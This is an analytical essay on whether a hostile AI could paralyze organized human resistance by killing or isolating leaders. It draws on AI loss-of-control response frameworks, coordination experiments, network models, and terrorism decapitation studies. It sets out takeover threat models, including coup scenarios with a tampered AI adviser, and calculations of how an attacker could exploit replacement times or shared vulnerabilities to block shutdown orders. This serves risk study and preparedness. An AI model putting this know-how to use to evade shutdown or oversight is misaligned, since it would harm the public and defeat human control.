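# Leadership decapitation as a way for a hostile AI to paralyze organized human resistance

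## What leadership decapitation is and why it is discussed as an AI threat

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of Iran's war with Israel and the United States, a strike killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader since 1989. Later strikes killed much of its political and military elite. Iran quickly replaced the dead and kept fighting, as Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) recounts.

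Leadership decapitation means killing, capturing or isolating an organization's leaders to weaken or stop it. States have used it against enemy governments, terrorist groups and drug cartels. Some people who write about the dangers of AI think a hostile AI might use it too, meaning a system or group of systems that acts to take or keep power against human opposition. Such an AI would face billions of people. But if people can stop it only by acting together, and they act together only because a fairly small number of politicians, officers and engineers direct them, then removing those leaders might be enough to paralyze resistance. Iran's survival after attacks on its leaders is a reason not to assume this would work, although Iran was a single state and its attackers were human.

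### Methods and outcomes

Researchers on terrorism tend to count deaths and arrests. Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*, which introduces a roundtable on a book by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, defines decapitation as the removal by death or arrest of a leader or of high-ranking leadership. The American killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 fits, and so does Peru's capture in 1992 of Abimael Guzmán, head of the Maoist insurgents known as the Shining Path. (The insurgents withstood that loss, according to Jordan's book, *Leadership Decapitation*.)

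Decapitation can also mean isolating leaders, so that they are alive but cannot receive information, or cannot give orders that anyone believes. Military planners have long hoped to do this. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) describes the theory that strikes on command centres and communications will leave a government unable to reach its commanders in the field. A president can be isolated even while the phones work, if officers suspect that every call from the president is fake. Isolation also creates a legal problem because, unlike a dead president, a silent one may not need a successor.

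What happens to the organization afterwards is a separate matter, and arguments about decapitation often go wrong by running four different outcomes together.

Disruption is a temporary loss of speed or quality in what an organization does. In 2016 an American drone strike killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour. The movement chose another leader and retook Afghanistan in 2021.

Paralysis is a period in which an organization still exists but cannot make or carry out collective decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government that cannot convene to pass laws, perhaps because of a pandemic, even though its members may all be in good health.

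Collapse means that the organization stops existing or stops functioning as one body. Salvador Allende's government in Chile collapsed in the military coup of September 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the coup as a historical parallel for a sudden loss of control to AI.

In capitulation, the organization survives but its new leaders accept the attacker's demands. Yeganeh's example is Venezuela, where Delcy Rodríguez replaced the ousted Nicolás Maduro and has offered only token resistance to Washington.

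These outcomes are easy to confuse because the usual case for decapitation treats one as a route to another. DePetris (2026), in *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime*, rejects the argument that if experienced leaders are removed, their replacements will run the war badly, the country's defences will suffer, and whoever is left will sue for peace. This prediction that disruption will lead to capitulation can fail at any step. The replacements may be competent. They may also be angrier, or find that a foreign attack has made compromise politically riskier at home.

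A state that attacks another state usually wants a change of policy, which requires someone left in office with the authority to agree to it. A hostile AI might only need to paralyze resistance until people could no longer stop it. Whether decapitation would achieve this depends heavily on replacement time, the time between losing a leader and having a successor whose orders are obeyed. If governments can replace their leaders in two days and the AI needs a month, decapitation gains it very little, but if those times are reversed, it could be decisive.

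### What organized resistance asks of people

Organized resistance is opposition that needs many people or organizations to act on a shared plan, such as closing data centres in a dozen countries on the same day. An engineer unplugging one server does not qualify.

*A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* (Freeman, 2014) argues that attacks on leaders are most likely to work when the leaders provide functions that the organization relies on. The theory is about terrorist groups, but it applies easily to resistance against an AI. People would have to notice the danger, decide what to do, give the orders and carry them out, all in more than one country. The effect of losing a leader would depend on which of these functions the leader provided and whether somebody else could provide them.

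Detecting a loss of control falls mainly to technical people. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection now relies on tests before a model's release and monitoring by the companies that build the models, with limited checking by outsiders. They also found no consensus on which warning signs matter most. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, oversight is spread across partly overlapping instruments rather than organized as a single system. This offers some protection against decapitation, because no one person's death would end all detection. However, it may be nobody's job to combine the evidence, and the few people who understand a particular model may all work for one company.

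After an engineer raises an alarm, somebody has to get a government to decide how to respond. The London policy institute Chatham House warns that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and wants channels between technical experts and policymakers to be in place beforehand. In the United States, a very small group would probably make the decision. In exercises on advanced AI crises run by the American research institute RAND, participants play a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level national security body. Somani and colleagues report that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A deputy could follow a written threshold, but without one the response depends on the judgment of particular people and on whether others accept their authority.

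*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the orders themselves, sorting responses into three classes by severity. Measures in the mildest class stay within a single data centre, and the developer can usually take them without outside help. The middle class includes cutting networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most severe class, governments shut down power and production, probably disrupting medical care, food and water for billions of people. Each class needs authorization from a higher level than the one before, and the most severe needs the highest political authority. The fewest people can therefore order the measures that would matter most against a capable AI.

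Gruetzemacher describes circuit-breakers that need no leader at the moment of crisis, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls. But in the framework these are mostly for accidents. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, Gruetzemacher calls for people to authorize each step of escalation, and considers automatic triggers poorly suited to the harshest measures because a false alarm would do so much damage. This is sensible, but it makes human leaders indispensable in the very case where an adversary would have a reason to remove them. Gruetzemacher partly acknowledges this problem in a footnote, suggesting that some protocols may need to default to shutdown if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure.

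Carrying out the orders takes far more people than giving them, including data-centre staff, network engineers, grid operators and soldiers. No attacker could remove them all by targeting leaders. But they face a coordination problem: each will act only if they expect enough others to act too. A grid operator who blacks out a city does terrible harm for nothing if no one else acts. Part of a leader's role is to assure each person that everyone else has received the same order.

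Organized resistance is harder when an AI is spread across several countries. Gruetzemacher notes that governments must then coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty, and no world authority exists to choose between the two. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no defined centre of authority, and that its resilience has depended on having many parts that do not all fail in the same way. Humanity therefore has no single leadership to remove, and killing one country's cabinet leaves every other cabinet in place. But a plan that needs several governments to act together can stall when one of them stops responding, and some governments matter more than others because the world's data centres are not spread evenly.

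### Where the idea appears in writing about AI

Writers in this literature mention decapitation fairly often, but usually in passing. Chin and colleagues come closest to fitting it into a theory. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so a group that can no longer set goals has lost control completely. An AI could cause this by incapacitating whoever sets the goals, and they mention wars in which one state uses AI to "decapitate" the leadership of another. An AI could also knock out communications or transport so that a government or a company board cannot meet. Their real-world example is a regional outage of more than 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after an AI agent deleted and rewrote one of its software environments. The outage was an accident, and it interrupted services rather than governments. It shows that an AI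 can break things people depend on, but not that an AI could keep a cabinet from finding another way to communicate.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, includes a scenario in which a government tries to break up a hugely powerful AI company. The company's chief executive has a robot workforce build an army of drones, uses them to neutralise key military and government officials, and then declares himself acting head of state. In another scenario, conspirators tamper with the AI system that most of the military relies on for advice, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already settled. The officers who might have resisted are unharmed but do nothing. This resembles isolation, since the lawful leaders are still there but their subordinates believe the AI system instead.

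Humans lead both of these coups, which makes them imperfect evidence about a hostile AI, although Forethought adds that a deceptive AI might help such a coup succeed and then take power itself. In the first scenario, thousands of drones also patrol the capital and put down opposition after the officials are removed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might detect and respond to AI threats, similarly describes an AI that kills most human leaders at once and then defeats the world's militaries. If an AI can defeat the world's militaries, it is not obvious how much it needs to kill the leaders first. The paper presents the story only as an illustration. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives even less detail in its takeover sketch, which covers human opposition only with the words "Having subdued resistance".

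### Borrowed evidence

Little research directly addresses decapitation by an AI. Gruetzemacher calls even the broader subject of how to respond once an AI is out of control "nascent", with most of the relevant work less than a year old. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from other settings, and much of it concerns armed groups. Jordan's database alone contains 1,276 instances of leadership targeting, according to a review from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University. States, which would have to lead any resistance to an AI, are a different kind of organization and may be tougher. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center credits decapitation with large effects on young terrorist groups but finds that it has largely failed against state regimes and drug cartels.

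Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A mathematical model shows what follows if an organization works as the model assumes, and a laboratory group shows how a few strangers behave for an hour when little is at stake. Statistics on many real groups show how often decapitation and collapse go together, but not whether one caused the other. Natural experiments, in which chance decides who is affected (an assassin's bullet hits one ruler and narrowly misses another), are much better at isolating causes, but they are few and mostly concern single leaders. A case history can show who did what in the hours after a leader died, but not whether the next case would go the same way. Emergency plans record what an organization intends to do. A scenario shows that a sequence of events is conceivable and what must be true for it to happen, but not how likely it is.

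The statistics are hard to interpret because governments don't choose which leaders to remove at random. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), summarizing an earlier article by Jordan, reports that 70 percent of the terrorist groups that never suffered decapitation collapsed, and that the groups whose leaders were targeted collapsed less often. Perhaps killing a leader sometimes helps a group survive; Jordan thinks the attack may invigorate it. But governments also put their effort into hunting the leaders of groups that frighten them, and those are likely to be large, established groups that would have lasted anyway. Small groups with no money can collapse without any of their members being arrested.

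The bias can also make decapitation look more effective than it is, because leaders are easier to catch when their organizations are already failing. Peru arrested Óscar Ramírez Durand, a later leader of the Shining Path, in 1999. By then, according to Jordan's book, the group had lost many of its members and its structure was badly weakened. A researcher who counted that arrest as a success would be crediting it with a decline that had already happened.

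The historical record covers only leaders whom human governments wanted to remove and were able to reach. An AI might choose different people and a different moment, so even a perfectly measured average effect across past cases could be a poor estimate of the effect of an AI's attack.

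## Models and laboratory groups: what losing the centre does to coordination

Laboratory researchers can choose who leads a group and who can talk to whom, which historians cannot do. A mathematical model can simulate the same government losing its leaders a thousand times. Neither method involves a real government, but both help to explain why losing a leader would stop other people from acting.

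### The need for a common signal

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) uses a riotous mob as an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its members need to know exactly when to act, because the police can deal with anyone who starts alone. A leader solves this by giving the signal. But the authorities can often identify the leader, and they may stop a crowd they could not have fought by removing that one person.

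The same thing can happen to people who badly want to act. Suppose 100 operators of data centres and power stations can stop a hostile AI if at least 60 of them shut down together. Each operator gains 10 points by joining a shutdown that succeeds, loses 40 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 80 percent.

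Suppose there is no announcer, and each operator thinks every other operator is 50 percent likely to act. The shutdown needs at least 59 of the other 99, and the chance of getting them is about 4 percent, so nobody acts. Now suppose a trusted official orders the shutdown on a channel everyone hears, and each operator thinks every other is 90 percent likely to obey. Success is then practically certain, so all 100 act. The operators want the same things and face the same AI in both cases.

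The plan can fail even while the official is still giving orders. If operators expect 65 percent obedience, each is about 89 percent confident of success and acts. If they expect 60 percent, confidence falls to about 57 percent and nobody acts. A rumour that the order might be fake could lower expected obedience by that much. The result also depends on the penalty for joining a shutdown that fails. If it were 10 points instead of 40, operators would need only 50 percent confidence to act, and even the doubted order would work. People therefore need less trust in whoever gives the order when the measure is easy to reverse.

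Schelling's mob can also manage without a leader if everyone sees an incident and knows that the others have seen it. The killing of a president would be such an incident, so an open attack on leaders could set off the resistance it was supposed to prevent, provided that people already knew what to do next. Grid operators need instructions far more than rioters do. Quietly isolating the president would give people no such event to react to.

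Shared expectations can also outlive the people who hold them. Schelling observes that armies often preserve the name and history of a regiment that has lost most of its soldiers, because newcomers learn from the tradition what everyone expects of them. For the same reason, a ministry with settled habits may survive the loss of its minister, but a committee newly created by governments to deal with an AI has no such habits to rely on.

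### Leaders in laboratory games

Economists have tested leaders in the weak-link game, in which each player chooses a level of effort and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest choice in the group. High effort pays only if everyone else also chooses high effort, and in earlier research large groups had rarely reached the best outcome. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, tested whether a leader could help. After two rounds, a randomly chosen leader read out a prepared statement encouraging the group to coordinate. Pairs did well afterwards, but groups of ten did not.

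Weber and colleagues found that the players credited or blamed their leaders for differences that came from the size of the group. Survivors of a real crisis may make the same mistake, so their testimony that one person held the group together is weak evidence that the group would have collapsed if that person had died.

Leaders help more in some other games. In *Leadership and Credibility in N-Person Coordination Games*, Wilson and Rhodes (1997) had groups of four play games in which a leader could send followers a signal. Leadership was crucial to coordination, but it helped much less when followers were unsure what type of leader they had. The grid operators had similar doubts about their official.

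Credibility can also take time to build. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders knew more than their followers about whether a joint investment would pay, and could recommend it. Leaders sometimes held back recommendations that might have earned them money, which made followers more likely to listen when they did recommend investing. A successor may take office without such a record. If so, replacing a leader takes until subordinates are willing to take a risk on the successor's word, which may be well after the swearing-in.

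Other results suggest ways to coordinate after the usual channels have gone. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, advised pairs of players to choose the best joint option in a thirteen-round weak-link game. In one version an experimenter read the advice aloud, so everyone knew that everyone had heard it. In the weakest version players simply received it. Both versions improved coordination compared with no advice, so a resistance that had lost its broadcasters might still coordinate through private messages. But pairs are the easiest groups to coordinate, and Weber's results with groups of ten suggest that the effect may not hold in larger groups.

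Groups may also need a leader to combine what different members know. Brandts and Cooper (2025) compared groups in which a manager chose everyone's actions with groups in which members chose for themselves, and varied who could talk to whom. Groups coordinated easily, but they did better than the safe option on average only when the manager was in control and all three people could chat freely, because members then rarely lied about their private information. If that holds more widely, leaders who can send orders but receive no reports will coordinate people on poor plans.

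These experiments make it plausible that doubt about a leader weakens coordination, but the players had so little at stake that we can't use the size of the effect in the laboratory to estimate its size in a cabinet.

### Pape's reply

Air-power theorists applied similar reasoning to whole states. John Warden, an American air force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argued that decapitation can cause a regime to collapse. Stoil (2026) expects this theory to fail in Iran. The best-known reply to the theory is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape.

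Pape mainly argues that national leaders do not direct modern armies closely enough for their absence to cause paralysis. Battles involve too many units moving too quickly for anyone in a capital to direct. Leaders decide where the main effort should go and sometimes approve plans that others have written, and commanders in the field do the rest. Even Stalin's supreme command, the Stavka, which could intervene in any battle, was too far away to know what was happening, so it sent members to the front with authority to give orders there. Yeganeh, who applies Pape's argument to Iran, concludes that centralized politics need not mean centralized military operations.

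The orders leaders give can be very short, so a telephone, radio or courier can carry them. Pape compares running a battle to managing a railway, where a few broken lines cause jams all over the network. Sending a national order is more like driving, since a driver can take another road if one is closed. If all communication is cut for a while, commanders often have authority to act in an emergency without asking.

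Pape also argues that successors often want the same war as the leaders they replace, and that outsiders are bad at predicting who the successors will be. In March 2026 Pape wrote that decapitation in nationalist conflicts often works tactically but fails strategically. A tactical success at the right moment might be enough for a hostile AI that needed only to paralyze resistance.

The argument about short orders is harder to answer, but it depends on timing. Major changes of strategy take days or weeks to carry out, so in Pape's wars a few hours without contact rarely matter. Armies at war also already have plans and orders. In the early hours of an AI crisis, subordinates may have no plan to continue, and the order that fails to reach them may be the first.

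Pape accepts that timing matters lower down the chain of command. Attacks on field headquarters and supply lines do most harm when fronts are moving and both sides are racing to concentrate their forces. Pape counts the Allied air campaign around the 1944 Normandy landings as a success of this kind. When fronts are static, late reinforcements can still be useful. An AI that was quickly copying itself to new data centres would create a race similar to the one on a moving front.

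According to War on the Rocks, critics found Pape's division of air strategy into punishment, risk, denial and decapitation too mechanistic. The criticism applies here because an attacker can combine methods, and losing a minister is easier to survive when the power is on.

### Groups and networks with a centre

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt studied groups with very few communication channels, unlike Pape's generals, who have many. Bavelas devised measures of how central each position in a group is, and Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, tested whether centrality changes how people behave.

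Leavitt seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a table with partitions, so they could communicate only by passing written cards through slots. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. Opening and closing the slots created four patterns, with five groups in each. In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the circle, each could write to two neighbours. Every group solved fifteen problems. Results for the other two patterns, a chain and a Y, mostly fell between those for the wheel and the circle.

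| Average per group | Circle | Wheel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fastest correct solution, in seconds | 50.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of one's own job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 46.7 |

Five people need at least eight messages to solve the problem, and every wheel group solved it in eight at least once. In theory the circle had an advantage, because it could finish in three steps if perfectly organized, the fewest possible for any group of five. But no circle group settled on a consistent method. The wheel groups usually had one by the fourth or fifth problem, because having a centre meant they didn't have to agree on how to work. Nearly everyone in the wheel groups named the person in the centre as the leader.

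The centre was also a single point of failure for wheel groups. In one group, the student in the centre mistook incoming information for finished answers and passed it on to everyone. The group was completely stuck for several problems and recovered only when that student's confusion cleared up. Circle groups made more mistakes, but they corrected 61 percent of them, a higher share than in any other pattern.

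Leavitt never removed anyone, but the effect can be worked out from the layout of each group. Without the centre of the wheel, the remaining four people cannot communicate at all. A circle that loses a member becomes a chain of four, and everyone can still reach everyone else. Even so, the four could not be sure of the answer. Each card lacks a different symbol, so four cards narrow the possibilities to two, and only the missing student's card would settle which is right. Spare channels cannot replace knowledge that only one person had, which is a reason to worry about losing the few engineers who understand a particular AI model.

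Real organizations can open a new channel or promote someone, which Leavitt's students could not do. They also have rivalries and laws. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a follow-up study, acknowledges that the design leaves out the complexities of large social groups. The experiment shows that a centre can make a small group both efficient and fragile, but it provides little evidence about how long a state would take to recover from losing one.

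Physicists have studied much larger networks, though without people in them. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. They then deleted nodes, at random or starting with the most connected.

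Losing a random 5 percent of its nodes did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes of the scale-free network, but losing the most connected 5 percent doubled it. The scale-free network broke into fragments after losing about 18 percent of its nodes, starting with the most connected, whereas the even network lasted until about 28 percent, however the researchers chose the nodes. Real networks with hubs were even more fragile. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes fell apart after losing the most connected 3 percent, and a sample of the web after losing the most connected 6.7 percent. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, reports the same contrast between random and targeted losses in food webs.

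This is a good reason not to judge an organization's resilience by how it copes with illness and retirement, which remove people more or less at random. But the thresholds are high compared with the share of members that decapitation would remove. Three percent of the Internet map is nearly 190 nodes, and 18 percent of the larger model is 1,800. Killing a cabinet of 20 in an organization of 10,000 removes only 0.2 percent of its members.

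The bigger difference is that deleted nodes are never replaced, and the remaining nodes neither take over their links nor form new ones. In the model, a message also counts as delivered if a path exists, whoever sends it. In a ministry, the best-connected person may be an assistant who knows everyone but cannot order a shutdown, while the minister, who can, may have few direct contacts.

### The replacement race

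Governments do replace their leaders, and an attacker can go after the replacements. If both continue for long enough, the share of time for which a post is vacant is:

replacement time / (replacement time + average survival time)

The formula holds because each round of the race has one period when the post is empty and one when it is filled. If replacing a leader takes 3 days and each new leader survives for 30, the post is vacant 3 days in every 33, or about 9 percent of the time. If new leaders survive for only one day, it is vacant 3 days in every 4, or 75 percent. Because only the ratio of the two times matters, quick succession can make up for poor protection. A government whose leaders last a day can reduce vacancy to 4 percent by replacing them within an hour.

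The formula is only as accurate as the two times it uses. If a leader survives by hiding so well that nobody can reach them, the post is in effect vacant.

Average vacancy can also be a misleading measure of how much an attacker gains. Even at 9 percent vacancy, there is a three-day gap about once a month, so an AI that needed only two days would get them from the first removal. An AI that needed a month without opposition might fail even at 75 percent, because somebody would be in office one day in four. One day is long enough to send one of Pape's short orders, provided that people have prepared for it and believe it.

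The risk that vacancies will block a decision depends on how many officeholders must approve it. Suppose there are three posts, each vacant 9 percent of the time and independent of the others. If all three holders must agree, decisions are blocked about 25 percent of the time, because at least one post is empty. If any one holder can decide alone, decisions are blocked only when all three posts are empty, which happens less than 0.1 percent of the time. Rules that require several signatures protect against rash or rogue orders, but they make decapitation easier.

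### Removing everyone at once

An attacker who removes all the possible successors at once does not have to act faster than a government can replace its leaders. Suppose a government has ten people who could take charge, and an attack removes each with 90 percent probability, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten are removed is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent. The chance that nine such governments all lose all ten is 0.9 to the power of 90, or about 8 in 100,000. On average, nine of the ninety people would survive.

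This result is very sensitive to the attacker's reliability. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of removing each person, the chance of removing all ninety rises to about 40 percent. Nobody knows what success rate a very capable AI would have.

The calculation also assumes that one survivor anywhere is enough to keep resistance going, which makes nine governments that can each act alone very hard to decapitate. If a plan needs all nine to take part, the attacker only has to remove all ten people in one of them. With the original 90 percent figure, the chance of this happening to at least one government is about 98 percent, so the plan is easier to stop than one that depends on a single government.

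The weakest assumption is that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the ten people gather in one place and an attack on that place succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of losing them all is 90 percent instead of 35. People in different places can also be lost together if they share a weakness, for example if several governments rely on the same communications system or the same AI adviser. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a flaw leads to the loss of all ninety people at once, the chance of losing everyone is at least 10 percent, more than a thousand times the figure under independence. Adding more successors who rely on the same system would not lower it below 10 percent.

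Links between targets can also help the defenders. If the attacks are not simultaneous, the first one warns everyone else, who can then scatter or hand over their authority before the next.

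## Statistical studies of armed groups that lost their leaders

Armed groups lose their leaders much more often than governments do, so political scientists have enough cases to study the effects statistically, but they have reached opposite conclusions. Jenna Jordan (2009) found that decapitation usually fails and may even prolong a group's life. Patrick Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, found that it helps governments defeat insurgents, and Bryan Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, found that it shortens the lives of terrorist groups. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from differences in how they counted.

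### Jordan's two-year test

Jordan's 2009 study covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which governments killed or arrested terrorist leaders. An incident counted as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports that 17 percent met this standard. Large, old and religious groups tended to carry on, while groups built around an ideology such as Marxism were the easiest to stop.

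Jordan doubted that decapitation was the cause even in the 17 percent of cases where a group collapsed after losing its leader, because groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often, especially among large, old and religious groups. But this gap may only reflect which groups governments chose to target.

Groups that survived the loss of leaders were not always weaker. Jordan studied three groups closely and found that losing leaders made little difference to the damage done by the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia, a Marxist group. The Palestinian group Hamas and the Basque separatists of ETA carried out more attacks or deadlier ones after losing leaders. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Jordan's explanation is that younger and more radical leaders may take over.

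In 2010 a New York Times reporter used Jordan's results to suggest that the recent killing of two al-Qaeda leaders in Iraq might work, because the Iraqi branch was only seven years old and shrinking. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi became the branch's next leader, and four years later it declared a caliphate. One case can't refute an average, but this one is a reason not to rely on age and size to predict what a particular group will do.

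### Comparing hits with misses

Johnston tried to avoid selection bias by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. Governments choose when to try, but success can depend on chance events such as a late change of itinerary. His data cover 90 campaigns against insurgents from 1975 to 2003. He found 118 attempts on top leaders in news reports, of which 46 succeeded. In the year before an attempt, campaigns where it would succeed and those where it would fail were similar in wealth, type of government, number of soldiers and terrain. The only noticeable difference was in population, and the evidence for it was weak.

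When an attempt to remove a leader succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. This is a big effect, since governments won in only about 5 percent of campaign-years. But Johnston puts the chance of victory after a removal at 25 to 30 percent, so most governments that removed a leader did not win that year.

The results on violence are less certain. The simplest comparisons showed no clear difference in deaths or attacks. When Johnston controlled for region and type of attempt, he estimated that attacks fell by about half to four-fifths. Failed attempts did not detectably reduce the government's chances, which is evidence against the idea that a failed attack strengthens the other side.

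Johnston's design depends on luck deciding which leaders survive, and in some cases it plainly didn't. The list of removed leaders, which runs to 2009, includes Velupillai Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers. Prabhakaran died as the Sri Lankan army overran the last of the group's territory, so the army's victory exposed him. With only 46 removals and outcomes measured within the same year, a few cases like this could make decapitation look considerably more effective than it is.

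The same list includes organizations that kept replacing their leaders. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group lost five leaders between 1992 and 2002. Sierra Leone's Foday Sankoh appears twice, in 1997 and 2000, because he returned after his first capture.

Sri Lanka's other insurgency, the communist JVP, is a better example of decapitation working. It relied heavily on its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, for planning and inspiration. After his capture during each of its two uprisings, the remaining commanders still had fighters but could not act together to carry out operations he had already planned. The group was nearly paralyzed, and the government soon defeated it.

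### Price and the age of the group

Price studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. With a few exceptions, each had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. This requirement excluded groups such as Germany's Autonomous Decorators, listed in a standard terrorism database for throwing bags of paint at the interior ministry. The groups lost leaders to death or capture 204 times.

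Price used a survival model instead of setting a deadline. Medical researchers use such models to compare patients who have had a treatment with patients who have not, and here the treatment was losing a leader. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on how long the model allowed the effect to last.

Multiples like these can make the loss of a leader seem more decisive than it is. If 4 percent of groups would normally end in a given year, a fivefold increase raises that to 20 percent, and 80 percent still survive. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

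The effect was much stronger in young groups. Price's estimate of how many times likelier a group is to end follows this formula, in which t is 0 in the first year of the group's life and rises by 1 each year:

e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

Price estimates that a terrorist group that loses its leader in its first year is about 8.8 times as likely to end as a group that keeps its leader. The ratio is about 8.1 in the second year and falls by half in roughly ten years. After about twenty years, Price concludes, decapitation may have no effect.

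Price also found that groups were more likely to end after any change of leader. In the year of the change, the risk was 4.7 times as high when a leader resigned, 5.8 times when the group threw the leader out, and 7.2 times after decapitation, but the differences between these figures are not reliable. Succession itself might endanger a group, but leaders also resign or are thrown out because their group is already failing.

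Deaths from illness and accidents are better evidence because they have little to do with how well a group is doing. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times as likely to end eventually, although the result was only marginally significant. None ended in the year the leader died.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Cases | Compared with | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
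| Jordan, 2009 | 298 incidents | Groups that kept their leaders | Two years of inactivity | 17 percent succeeded |
| Johnston | 118 attempts, 46 successful | Failed attempts | War ends or government wins that year | Victory 32 points likelier |
| Price | 204 removals, 207 groups | Groups that had not lost a leader | The group ends, however long it takes | 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end |

Jordan's 17 percent is a share of incidents, which overrepresents groups that survive because they can lose leaders repeatedly. If nine groups each end after losing one leader and a tenth survives 91 losses, 90 percent of the groups have ended, but only 9 percent of the removals ended a group. The two shares also differ in Price's data, though by less. The 40 groups that ended within two years were 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader, but only about 20 percent of removals were followed by a group's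 end, which is close to Jordan's figure.

The results also depend on which groups are compared. In Jordan's data, 70 percent of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed. In Price's, 58 percent of such groups had ended by 2008, compared with 71 percent of those that had lost a leader. Price had excluded groups that did almost nothing, many of which disappear without losing a leader. A comparison that includes more of these groups will make losing a leader look less harmful.

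Jordan calls religious groups the most resilient, while Price calls them more fragile than nationalist groups, but they disagree partly because they compare different figures. In Price's data, just under half of the religious groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with about a fifth of those that had not lost one. Among nationalist groups, 64 percent of those that lost a leader had ended, compared with 61 percent of those that had not. Losing a leader was therefore associated with a much larger increase in the share of religious groups that ended, but religious groups that lost a leader were still more likely to survive than nationalist groups that did.

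Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised both rivals' work but argued that failed attempts are the wrong comparison, because a group that survived one attempt may have lost leaders in others. Jordan proposed comparing with groups that never lost a leader. That is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to hunt leaders at all, but comparing successful and failed attempts is a better way to find out what the loss itself does to an organization. Johnston ran a separate analysis that included years without any attempt, and the estimated effect of removing a leader hardly changed.

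Jordan's stronger objection concerns which leaders Johnston counted. The data include only the top leader, whose loss probably matters most, and omit any senior colleagues the group may have lost earlier. A group that collapsed after losing its top leader may have done so because it had lost a whole layer of senior leaders. The data also omit most of the years after 2003, when many removals failed to destroy the targeted groups.

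The two sides also disagree about how long after a leader's loss to judge the effect. Price thinks using a two-year deadline is like judging chemotherapy by its immediate side effects. Jordan replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else probably finished it. An AI trying to prevent a shutdown would care about a much shorter period than either. The studies are much better at detecting collapse than paralysis. Price counted a group as inactive only after two years without a violent attack, so an organization that could do nothing for a month and then recovered would count as a survivor.

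Johnston disagrees with both of them about the effect of age. In campaigns that lasted more than ten years, removing a leader raised the chance of victory by about 46 percentage points, compared with 28 in shorter ones. But the estimate for long campaigns rests on only 27 observations. Jordan adds that dividing campaigns only at the ten-year mark could hide a loss of effect after twenty years.

Attack counts are the least reliable evidence in this debate. Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State, points out in Texas National Security Review that Jordan's later book attributes five attacks in 2006 to the Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda. The group issued 1,104 statements that year, more than 90 percent of which claimed at least one attack. Armed groups exaggerate, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 200-fold. The low figure came from the Global Terrorism Database, which Johnston also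 used to measure violence, so the problem affects both sides of the debate.

### Why some groups survive

Jordan's book, *Leadership Decapitation*, shifted the question from whether groups survive the loss of leaders to why they do. According to Texas National Security Review, its dataset covers more than 1,000 instances of leadership targeting against 180 groups, including attacks on senior figures below the top. The book attributes survival to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. A bureaucracy has a chain of command, so people know who takes over. Popular support brings in recruits and money whoever is in charge. An ideology that comes from the surrounding community does not need a particular leader to explain it.

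Hamas has all three, and its leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, according to NDU Press. The book also predicted that the Islamic State would quickly replace Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi if he died. After he died during an American raid in October 2019, the group appointed a successor whose real name it would not reveal. Its followers were loyal to the office, and Whiteside notes that none of the group's foreign branches renounced their allegiance.

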